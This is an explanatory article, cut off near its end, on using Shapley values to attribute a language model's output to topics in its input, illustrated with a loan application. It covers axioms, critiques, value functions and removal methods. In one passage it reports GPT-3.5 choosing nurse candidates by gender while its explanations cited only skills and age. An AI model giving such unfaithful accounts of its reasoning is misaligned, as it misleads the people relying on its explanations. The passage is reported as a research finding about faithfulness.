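# Shapley-value attribution of language model outputs to topics, and its faithfulness when topics are correlated

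## What does it mean to attribute a language model's output to topics?

Topic attribution explains a language model's answer by dividing credit for it among the topics in the text that the model read. A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes an answer by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities. This procedure doesn't record which parts of the text mattered, so an analyst has to infer that, usually by changing the text and seeing how the answer changes. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, is a popular way to turn the results into one number per topic.

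Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application in which the applicant describes her income, employment and debts in prose, and asks how likely she is to repay. The model answers 60%, and the loan officer wants to know how much each of the three subjects contributed to that figure. Each subject is a *topic*, a named category to which the analyst assigns parts of the text and which counts as one unit when the analyst divides the credit. An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per topic, that are meant to be the topics' contributions to the output. It applies to one output for one input, so income may matter a great deal for this applicant and hardly at all for the next. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), which also uses a loan as its example, describes the problem as distributing the score for a specific applicant.

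AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. They gave three open-weight language models real applications from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, and asked each model for the probability of full repayment. They then estimated Shapley values for 21 items, including annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Their inputs were lists of labelled fields, one per line, so they didn't have to decide where a topic starts and stops in running prose.

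### Why topics and not words

A loan officer can do very little with scores for individual words, the obvious alternative to scoring topics. She could tell an applicant that existing debts counted against the application, but it would be no use saying that the word "since" did. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) argues that word-level methods often pick out function words such as "the" and "is", and that removing single words from a sentence destroys the context that gave them meaning. For example, deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" reverses the meaning, whereas deleting everything about debts leaves an application that is incomplete but still readable.

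Attributing output to topics rather than words also takes much less computation. Calculating the Shapley value requires the model's output for every combination of units, which means 8 combinations for three topics but 2³⁰⁰ for a page of 300 words.

Analysts choose the unit to suit the question. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) works with pieces of price news in a prompt, such as energy prices and food prices, and switches each between a scenario value and an average one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start with large units such as paragraphs or sentences and split them into phrases or words only where the large unit matters. Large units can hide opposing effects, though. If the income section reports a high salary and also mentions that the contract ends in June, the two facts may push the score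 in opposite directions, but "income" gets only a single number.

Related work looks for topics inside the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits the model's internal representation into human-readable concepts to answer the question "What topics/ideas are responsible for that?" By contrast, the topics in the loan example are parts of the input, which an analyst can remove without examining the model's internals.

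### Turning the answer into one number

A language model produces text, so we have to convert its answer to a single number before we can use subtraction to measure how much the debts section lowered it. There are several ways to convert the answer, and they do not all measure the same thing.

The simplest output to explain is the probability of a single token. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats a language model as a classifier with a very large number of classes and explains the log probability of one of them, such as the token "Yes" after "Should the bank lend?" AlMarri and colleagues instead had the model write out a probability as part of its answer. A classifier with a few labels allows a weighted average over the labels. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses FinBERT, a language model tuned to financial text, and scores a sentence as the probability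 of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", so the score runs from −1 to 1. A bland sentence about a company's financial statement scores −0.04, and one reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores 0.94. The attribution divides the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

Free-form answers are harder to turn into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call any function that does this a *scalarizer*. Their scalarizers include the average log probability of the original answer's tokens given the altered input, and various measures of how similar the new answer is to the original. Amara and colleagues also measure similarity, using the cosine between vector representations of the two answers.

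The sign of a contribution has a different meaning when the model's output is scored by similarity to its original answer. If the model originally refused the applicant because of the debts section, debts get a negative number when the score is repayment probability. They get a positive number when the score is similarity, because the model refuses again when the debts section is included. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the bar chart could easily take the positive bar to mean that the debts helped the applicant.

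Language models also often generate text with some randomness, so the same input can give different scores on different runs. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the Shapley value's guarantees assume deterministic inference. From here on, the loan example uses a repayment score that is the same on every run.

### Coalitions and marginal contributions

A *coalition* is a subset of the topics, treated as present while the others are absent. Three topics give eight coalitions, including the empty set and the full set. The *value function* v(S) assigns a number to each coalition S, which here is the model's repayment score when the application contains only the topics in S. The analyst must choose how to make a topic absent. They might delete the employment section, replace it with something neutral, or fill in a likely guess, and the score may differ each time. The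 following figures are invented for illustration and assume the analyst has already made that choice.

| Topics present | Repayment score v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.70 |
| Employment | 0.68 |
| Debts | 0.35 |
| Income, employment | 0.74 |
| Income, debts | 0.58 |
| Employment, debts | 0.55 |
| Income, employment, debts | 0.60 |

A topic's *marginal contribution* is the change in v when that topic joins a given coalition. Income has four marginal contributions. It raises the score by 0.20 when added to an empty application, by 0.06 when added to employment, by 0.23 when added to debts, and by 0.05 when added to both. Income therefore has no single contribution until we choose one of these values or a way to combine them.

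The *leave-one-out score* uses only the last: the change in the output when one topic goes and all the others stay. For income that is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, for employment 0.02 and for debts −0.14. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies the same idea to the passages in a model's context, with the log probability of the model's response as the number:

score of passage i = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without passage i)

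This takes one run of the model on the full context and one more per passage. Three topics need little compute, but a long prompt can need a lot, so people work on shortcuts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out values with a number of model calls that depends on the error they tolerate and does not grow with the length of the prompt, provided the model's output satisfies a smoothness condition they call stability.

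The Shapley value uses all four of a topic's marginal contributions, averaging over every order in which the topics could be added. For the table above, it gives income 0.13, employment 0.11 and debts −0.14. The two methods therefore give employment different values, 0.02 and 0.11, although both calculations are correct and use the same eight numbers.

### Three questions behind one bar chart

Three people could read a bar chart of those three Shapley values as the answer to three different questions. The applicant wants to know what the output of the bank's model depends on, and so what she would have to change. An economist at the bank wants to know what information in the text of an application predicts an outcome in the world, in this case repayment. A manager who buys income records from one firm and employment records from another wants to know how to share credit fairly between them,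 and so how much to pay each.

Dependence and prediction differ when a model ignores a useful feature or uses a useless one. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the distinction precise by defining what it means for a feature to have zero importance in each sense. For dependence, the model's function must give the same result whatever value the feature takes. For prediction, there are several definitions: the feature is statistically independent of the outcome, it adds nothing once all the other features are known, or the best available predictor does equally well without it. The paper treats causal effects in the world separately from both. For example, a model that does not use the employment section gives employment zero importance in the sense of dependence, even if steady work is the best predictor of repayment.

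Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that two versions of the Shapley value can disagree about a feature the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. One version gave body mass index no credit, while the other gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses. They regard neither version as wrong in general. For a bank customer, they favour the version that credits only what the model uses. They tested this on LendingClub data by resetting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and the model's predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed that version's ranking. For a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, they prefer the version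 that spreads credit over correlated features, since any of those genes may be worth testing in the laboratory.

*The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts* (Lv, 2024) applies Shapley values only to prediction. It sorts sentences from stock analysts' reports into 17 topics and defines v(S) as the share of the variation in stock returns that the text in S can explain. Income statement analysis gets more than half the credit. The language model only turns sentences into numbers, so the result is about reports and markets, not the model's own answers.

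Fair sharing is a different kind of question because it can stay open even when all the facts are known. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking the way to a café. Persons A and B both advise turning left, person C advises turning right, and the walker turns left. She would still have turned left if only A or only B had stayed silent, but presumably not if both had. These facts don't determine how A and B should split the credit. Sengupta and colleagues would give nearly all of it to A, since B only repeats A, but an equal split seems at least as defensible. Yet the formal measure they propose scores each item by the information it adds to all the rest, so exact duplicates, including A, each get zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020)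 argues more generally that a rule designed to divide a payoff among players doesn't suit most of the uses people have for an explanation. That objection seems right for the applicant but has much less force for the manager with two suppliers to pay.

### Faithfulness

An attribution is *faithful* if it matches what the model's output depends on, as shown by intervening on the model or its input. Faithfulness therefore applies only to answers to the dependence question. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the more common definition, that a faithful interpretation accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. The concern in that paper is that a judge might see a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

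Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) showed in *Walk the Talk?* that changing a model's input can reveal an influence that its explanations omit. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When they swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70% of trials. None of the explanations mentioned gender. The same test can be applied to numerical topic scores, by changing one topic, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes as its score would lead us to expect.

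AlMarri and colleagues used Shapley values to judge their models' descriptions. One model's output described a high debt-to-income ratio as bad for repayment, but the model's Shapley values at high ratios were positive, and they counted the mismatch against the description. This inference is valid only if the Shapley values are faithful, which is in doubt here.

Even with perfect access to the model, whether an attribution is faithful depends on which intervention it is meant to predict. In the loan table, removing employment alone lowers the score by 0.02, which equals its leave-one-out score, while its Shapley value is 0.11. Removing income and employment together lowers the score by 0.25, which is close to the sum of their Shapley values (0.24) but far from the sum of their leave-one-out scores (0.07). Three attribution values cannot reproduce the scores for all eight combinations of topics,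 so they will match some interventions and miss others. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar difficulty across the field, in which researchers judge faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their verdicts can vary with the task and the model.

### Correlated topics and redundant topics

Income and employment cause the trouble in that table, and they are both correlated and redundant, which are separate properties. *Correlated topics* have contents that vary together across texts. Applicants with permanent jobs tend to earn more, so someone who has read only the employment section can make a fair guess at the income section. *Redundant topics* carry the same information for the output, so either can stand in for the other. In the table, income alone brings the score to 0.70 and employment alone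 to 0.68, but the two together reach only 0.74. Redundancy depends on what information is useful for the output, while correlation is a property of the collection of applications and would exist without any model.

Correlation and redundancy often go together, but *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses small examples to show that they can differ. Perfectly correlated variables are redundant, since the second adds no information, but variables with very high, imperfect correlation may both be necessary. In one example, two strongly correlated variables together separate two groups of points cleanly, while either variable alone leaves the groups overlapping. Income and monthly debt payments could behave like this. Richer people borrow more, so the two rise together, but repayment may depend on the gap between them, which can't be found from the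 section on income or the section on debt alone.

The LendingClub data contain two nearly redundant fields. Each loan has a grade from A to G and a sub-grade from A1 to G5, so anyone who knows the sub-grade knows the grade. For LightGBM, a conventional decision-tree model that AlMarri and colleagues trained for comparison, the average importance was 0.062 for sub-grade and 0.013 for grade. For the language model Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.046 for sub-grade and 0.079 for grade. The two models may rely on different fields, but the importances alone cannot rule out that some of the difference comes from how the method splits credit between two fields that contain almost the same information.

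## What do the Shapley axioms guarantee, and about what?

To calculate the Shapley values for the loan application, the analyst adds the three sections to an empty application one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score that each section brings. For topic i among n topics, the average is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the topics in S come before i. Three topics have six orders, and the scores in the loan table give these credits:

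| Order of arrival | Income | Employment | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, employment, debts | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| Income, debts, employment | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Employment, income, debts | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Employment, debts, income | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| Debts, income, employment | 0.23 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Debts, employment, income | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 0.132 | 0.107 | −0.138 |

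Employment's marginal contribution is at least 0.18 when it is added before income and at most 0.04 when it is added after. Its Shapley value of 0.107 is an average over both cases.

### Four axioms

Other averages are possible, so the choice of this one needs a defence. Lloyd Shapley gave one in 1953 by listing conditions that any fair division should meet and proving that only this formula meets them all. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, use the now standard list of four:

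- *Efficiency*: the topics' values add up to the whole change in v, from no topics to all of them.
- *Symmetry*: two topics get the same value if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither.
- *Null player*: a topic gets zero if adding it never changes v, whatever the coalition.
- *Additivity*: if v is the sum of two other value functions, each topic's value is the sum of its values under those two.

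According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley stated only three axioms, because his version of efficiency already implied that null players get nothing.

In the loan example, efficiency means that the three values add up to 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, the difference between the scores for this application and an empty one. The remaining 0.50 is not attributed to any topic. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero, but a language model returns an answer even to an empty application, so the score for that answer has to be subtracted. Leave-one-out scores satisfy symmetry and the null-player axiom but not efficiency. For this applicant they add up to −0.07, although the three sections together raised the score by 0.10.

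### Why only one rule satisfies them

The proof breaks v into scaled *unanimity games*. In the unanimity game for a coalition T, a coalition scores 1 if it includes every topic in T and 0 otherwise. If that game is scaled by a number α, the axioms allow only one way to divide it. Topics outside T never change the score, so they get zero. Topics inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts add up to α. Each topic in T therefore gets α divided by the size of T.

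Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, completes the argument by showing that every value function is a sum of scaled unanimity games in exactly one way. Additivity then fixes each topic's total. The scale factors are known as *dividends*, and Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, gives an explicit formula for them:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |K|) v(K), summed over every coalition K inside T

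For income and employment, the dividend is 0.74 − 0.70 − 0.68 + 0.50 = −0.14. The dividend is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of the two topics, and it is negative here because each topic adds less when the other is present. All the dividends for the loan are listed below.

| Coalition | Dividend | Share per member |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Employment | 0.18 | 0.18 |
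| Debts | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Income, employment | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Income, debts | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Employment, debts | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All three | −0.04 | −0.013 |

Income gets 0.20 − 0.07 + 0.015 − 0.013 = 0.132, as before. Written this way, the Shapley value starts with each topic's effect on its own and then splits every joint effect equally among the topics involved. The equal split comes from symmetry within each unanimity game, so it is not evidence that income and employment are equally responsible for their overlap of 0.14.

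Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify as a matter of fairness. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces it with *strong monotonicity*, which requires that a player's share not fall if v changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. For example, if the bank updates its model and the income section now raises the score by at least as much as before in every coalition, income's value can't go down, whatever has happened to the other topics. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule with this property.

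Strong monotonicity implies that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, and the proof uses only this consequence of strong monotonicity. A player whose marginal contributions are all zero must get the same share as in a game where every coalition scores zero. Symmetry and efficiency make that share zero. For other games, Young again writes v as a combination of unanimity games. If a player is outside some of these unanimity games, Young can drop those terms without changing the player's marginal contributions, which leaves a simpler game whose shares he already knows. The remaining players belong to every term, so they are interchangeable and split the rest equally.

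### Zero in v is not the same as unread by the model

Both proofs take v as given. They constrain how the three values are calculated from the eight scores in the loan table, but not where those scores come from. An analyst could fill the score column with random numbers and calculate an attribution that satisfied all four axioms, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about the bank's model.

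The null-player axiom assigns zero to any topic that never changes v, but a zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the topic. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on the employment section, and the analyst's reference input for that section describes a permanent full-time job. If an applicant has such a job, replacing her section with the reference changes nothing. Employment is then a null player in v and gets zero, although the model might well have refused the same applicant if she had been unemployed.

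A topic can also get credit when the model doesn't use it. If the analyst fills in a missing income section by guessing from the employment section, employment changes v even when the model doesn't use employment. Body mass index got credit this way in the earlier mortality example. The axiom guarantees that null players get zero, but a topic with zero need not be a null player, since its positive and negative contributions can cancel.

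### When irrelevant features outscore relevant ones

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) used cases like these to argue against the method. They had set out to check SHAP, a widely used program that estimates Shapley values for a model's input features, against exact calculations on small classifiers. SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact one. The exact values also seemed wrong to them when compared with a logical analysis of the classifiers.

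That analysis calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, and *irrelevant* otherwise. One example is a classifier with three binary features that returns the second feature when the first is 1 and the third when the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. The first two features form the only sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, so the third is irrelevant.

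Their value function v(S) is the classifier's average output over all inputs that share the given values for the features in S, with every input equally likely. Under this v, the irrelevant third feature gets a Shapley value of 1/8, because fixing it at 1 raises the average output among inputs where the first feature is 0. Those inputs count towards v even though the actual input isn't one of them.

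An irrelevant feature can even get the largest Shapley value. The main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) is a function of four binary features that returns 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone would flip the output, but if those three stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, while each of the others has −0.120.

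The arithmetic is correct. The four values add up to −3/16, which is the output of 0 minus the average output of 3/16, as efficiency requires. Feature 1 scores highly because learning that it is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The classifier does use feature 1, since changing it for the input (0, 1, 0, 0) would flip the output. "Irrelevant" therefore describes the feature's role at one input, whereas v averages over all inputs.

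Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about a tenth of the million or so pairs of function and input. An irrelevant feature had the single largest score in 1.9% of functions and about 0.16% of pairs. It is hard to say what these rates mean for trained models, because training doesn't pick truth tables at random. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can arise with any number of binary variables.

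Marques-Silva and Huang say that feature 1, the top-scoring feature in the four-feature example, plays no role either in setting this output to 0 or in changing it. They say this in reply to a possible defence of the scores, which is that feature 1 had a positive sign, so it was pushing towards 1 when the output was 0, and features should not be ranked by absolute size. They also found that irrelevant features outscored relevant ones of the same sign in 11.7% of functions.

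A more basic defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so they can be expected to disagree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds with cases in which a crucial feature gets a value of exactly zero, and doubts that any interpretation of the scores could stop such a zero from misleading people. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the simplest example, a model with two binary features. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, it returns −1/2 or 3/2 depending on the second. The input is (1, 1), so only a change to the first feature can alter the output.

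| Features fixed | Average output v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature contributes +1/4 when it is added first and −1/4 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature's value is 1/4. These values coherently describe how the expected output moves as one learns the features. But changing the second feature will not change the output, even though it has the higher score. This seems a serious defect for the loan applicant's purposes.

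### Blaming the value function

The critics' own diagnosis has changed. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. A year later, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* attributed the known failures solely to the choice of v, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats this. The Shapley formula stays, and a new value function goes into it:

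v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise

In the four-feature example, only the set {2, 3, 4} and the full set score 1. That is the unanimity game for features 2, 3 and 4, so each of them gets 1/3 and feature 1 gets 0. The two-feature example becomes the unanimity game for the first feature, which gets all the credit. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this v a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant, so the cancellations disappear.

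The new scores measure something narrower. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a topic counted for or against the applicant. For a numerical output such as a repayment score, the analyst must also choose how large a change counts as a different output. Calculating the new scores is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits for which a fast algorithm can compute ordinary SHAP scores exactly.

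A softer version sets v(S) to the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S are fixed. It needs only a small change to the SHAP program. On six small decision trees, the original program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified program never did. But this version has no general guarantee. For yes-or-no classifiers it is essentially the old value function, so the four-feature example still applies.

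For larger models, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. They compared the resulting program, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both. They measured how far the two programs' lists of the top five features agreed, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. The experiment shows that the choice of v can change a ranking completely, but it can't show which ranking is better because it has no standard of correctness apart from the two programs.

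The sufficiency test looks hard to apply to a language model. An analyst can't try every employment section that an applicant might write, and a single odd one that changed the answer would make v(S) zero. Testing only a sample is feasible, but the guarantee then covers only the texts in the sample. Still, the critics' move from attacking the formula to replacing v supports the point about the axioms. The original v and its replacement lead to attributions that both satisfy all four axioms but disagree about which features matter.

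### When the same input gives different scores

So far v(S) has been one fixed number for each coalition. If a language model's repayment estimate is partly random, the score for the income section alone might be 0.70 on one run and 0.66 on the next. Naudot and colleagues work out which axioms still hold when scores vary like this. Efficiency normally holds because, as topics arrive in order, each intermediate score enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the analyst calls the model again for each use of a score, the two copies no longer cancel. In the order income, employment, debts, the credits would add up to (0.70 − 0.50) + (0.74 − 0.66) + (0.60 − 0.74) = 0.14, although the score rose by only 0.10.

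They compare four ways to do the calculation. The first makes a new call for every term in the formula. The second stores each coalition's score and reuses it. The third calculates Shapley values within a window that slides along the list of topics, keeping all topics outside the window present, and averages the results. The fourth is leave-one-out. The call counts below use their formulas for ten topics and a window of three, and assume that the third method reuses scores within each window.

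| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh calls | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player are weaker guarantees than they seem. Naudot and colleagues point out that these axioms are conditional. For example, a topic gets a value of zero if adding it never changes the measured scores. With random outputs, the measured scores nearly always change a little, so a topic with no real effect will usually get a small nonzero value due to noise.

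Storing the scores restores efficiency and cuts the number of calls, but it fixes one random draw per coalition. The values then add up exactly, so users may think the model is less random than it is. A result from Biccari and colleagues bounds the effect of this randomness. If no coalition's score differs by more than ε between two value functions, no Shapley value differs by more than 2ε. In the loan example, a shift of at most 0.02 in each score can move a topic's value by at most 0.04, which is still enough to reverse the order of income and employment, whose values are 0.025 apart.

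Averaging several runs per coalition reduces the noise, but Naudot and colleagues note that it doesn't restore efficiency if the analyst draws new runs for every term. She can reduce the noise and restore efficiency by storing one average for each coalition and reusing it, though this takes several times as many calls as storing a single run. She avoids sampling noise if her score is a token probability read directly from the model.

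The sliding window has a different defect. Even without randomness, its attributions depend on the order in which the topics are listed. In the loan table with a window of two, if the analyst lists the topics as income, employment, debts, income shares its window with employment and gets 0.14. If she lists them as income, debts, employment, income shares its window with debts instead and gets 0.055, although the model's scores are the same. In the second list, employment is always present when the method tests income, so the method never measures how much income contributes without employment, which makes the shortcut risky for topics that overlap.

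Naudot and colleagues also ran the methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, asking it to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms and scoring each answer by its similarity to the answer for the full list. They took the fresh-call Shapley values as the gold standard. As the number of symptoms varied, stored scores matched these values most consistently, leave-one-out fluctuated, and a window of three fell in between. But the gold standard is a noisy estimate, and agreement with it measures how well a shortcut approximates the Shapley value, not whether either is faithful to the model.

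### Several outputs at once

A language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and a bank's model might return an interest rate as well as a repayment score. Biccari and colleagues prove that when the four axioms apply to the whole list of outputs, the attribution for each output must be its ordinary Shapley value, which depends on that output alone. A rule that satisfies the axioms therefore can't give income extra credit for the interest rate because income mattered so much for the repayment score.

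Unanimity games can be used to prove that an effect on one output earns no credit for another. In a unanimity game where a coalition affects only the interest rate, players outside the coalition get zero for every output, and members get identical lists of numbers. Those lists must add up to a total that is zero for every output except the interest rate, so members get no credit for the repayment score. Every game is a sum of such games, each affecting a single output, so the result holds in general. Biccari and colleagues note that joint explanations remain possible if one gives up an axiom or first combines the outputs into a single number.

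Most topic attributions for language models combine several outputs into one score before attributing it to topics. If the score is a weighted sum of the outputs, additivity lets the analyst calculate its attribution from the attributions of the separate outputs. FinBERT's sentiment score is a difference between two probabilities, so a topic's value for the score is the difference between its values for the two. Likewise, a topic's value for the average log probability of an answer's tokens is the average of its values for each token's log probability. Cosine similarity between two answers is not a weighted sum of separate outputs, so the analyst has to calculate its attribution directly. A topic that gets zero for similarity may still have raised the probability of some words and lowered that of others.

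## How is a topic taken out of the input, and what does the model then see?

An analyst who wants the score "without income" must decide what the model reads in place of the income section. Suppose the applicant writes that she earns $82,000 a year, has been a hospital nurse on a permanent contract since 2015, and owes $9,000 on a car. The table lists five ways to remove her income.

| Method | What the model receives | Question that the score answers |
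|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | The employment and debts sections only | What does the model answer when the application doesn't mention income? |
| Mark it as missing | Those two sections and "Income: unknown" | What does the model answer when it reads that the income is unavailable? |
| Insert a reference input | Those two sections and "Income: $60,000" | What would the model answer for the same applicant on a standard income? |
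| Fill it in from the other topics | Those two sections and a likely income for such a nurse, repeated for many likely incomes | What answer should someone expect who has read only the other sections? |
| Remove it from an embedding | No text; a second model receives numbers that represent the other sections | How well can the second model predict without the information on income? |

### Two value functions

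Reference inputs and filled-in text have exact definitions. Write f for the model's score, x_S for the sections in coalition S, and X_rest for the sections outside it. The *interventional value function* draws the missing sections from the whole collection of applications, whatever the present sections imply about them:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

E stands for the average over those draws. The simplest version uses a single *reference input* r, a neutral application that supplies every missing section:

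v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

The *conditional value function* draws the missing sections only from applications that match the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose incomes are either high or low, and the applicant's is high. With her employment and debts sections in place, the model's score is 0.60 if the income section shows a high income and 0.50 if it shows a low one. Half of all applicants have high incomes, so the interventional score without her income section is 0.55, as in the loan table. But among applicants with jobs and debts like hers, 80% have high incomes, so the conditional score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. Adding her income section last therefore raises the interventional score by 0.05 and the conditional score by 0.02, even though the model is the same. When topics are correlated, this gap can change which topic gets the credit.

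Both approaches have practical problems with text. An interventional draw can put a surgeon's job next to a student's income, and the model may react to the mismatch. A conditional draw needs income sections that suit this nurse. In practice, a second language model has to write them, so the attribution also depends on that model's predictions.

A single reference input is easier to use, but every contribution is then relative to it. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated default risk on LendingClub loans against a reference borrower who earns $60,000 a year. One applicant's income of $65,000 contributed −0.27, lowering the estimated risk, while another's income of $42,000 contributed +0.46, raising it. If the reference borrower had earned $40,000, the second applicant's income would probably have lowered his estimated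 risk.

### When the model fills the gap itself

A topic can be deleted from a language model's input without putting anything in its place, because the model will answer whatever text it gets. Conventional scoring programs often don't allow this, because they need a value in every field. But the language model may still infer the deleted information from the text that remains. It has learned from text in which jobs and salaries go together, so it may infer from "hospital nurse on a permanent contract" roughly what the nurse earns. The score without the income section then includes a guess at her income, and the employment section gets the credit for that guess.

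If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, they would obey the law of total probability:

P(repays | x_S) = Σ P(x_rest | x_S) × P(repays | x_S, x_rest)

where the sum runs over everything the missing sections could say. The right-hand side is the conditional value function, except that the model's own expectations replace the real frequencies. If its expectations about nurses were accurate, deleting the income section would give 0.58, not 0.55. An analyst who deletes text in order to measure dependence on the model alone may therefore be calculating something closer to the conditional version.

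We can't assume that deletion gives the conditional version either, because real models are not this consistent. Nan and colleagues cite research in which language models gave conflicting answers when asked whether an event would happen and whether it would not. A model might also ignore the omission, or treat it as a bad sign, since people with large debts have a reason not to mention them. We can't tell from the deletion score alone which of these happened.

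Marking the topic as "unknown" shows the model that information is missing, and Nan and colleagues warn that this biases the model. They say it can overestimate someone's risk of a disease merely because some of the information is "unknown", and that blanks and "not provided" cause the same problem. They don't report measuring this effect, but it seems plausible, and it would distort the attribution predictably. Suppose each "unknown" lowers the loan applicant's repayment score by 0.03. Adding any topic removes one "unknown", so every topic's Shapley value rises by 0.03, whatever the topic contains. The value for debts would go from −0.138 to −0.108.

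With a reference input, the model has no missing income to guess, but information about income elsewhere in the text remains. If the debts section mentions that the car payments take up 4% of her salary, the model can work out the salary from that sentence. The analyst would have to assign the sentence to income, to debts or to both, and the choice changes what "without income" means.

### Removing a topic from an embedding

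An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a piece of text. A researcher can compute one for each topic, give them all to a second, usually much simpler model, and then remove a topic by leaving out its numbers. Lv's study of stock analysts' reports, for example, uses representations of this kind. This method takes little compute because the language model processes each text only once and the second model does the rest.

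Embeddings mainly suit the prediction question, since the second model produces the output under study. If the language model processes the whole application before the analyst separates the embeddings by topic, the embeddings for employment may already reflect the income section. Embedding each section separately avoids this, but then the language model never processes the sections together.

### PRISM from start to finish

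Nan and colleagues' procedure, PRISM, uses Shapley values both to explain a probability and to produce it. When the input is prose, they first have a language model choose the topics, which they call factors. They ask for the smallest set of factors needed for the task, and require that the factors not overlap and that together they cover the necessary information. The model then summarises what the text contains on each factor, and these summaries replace the original text in all later steps.

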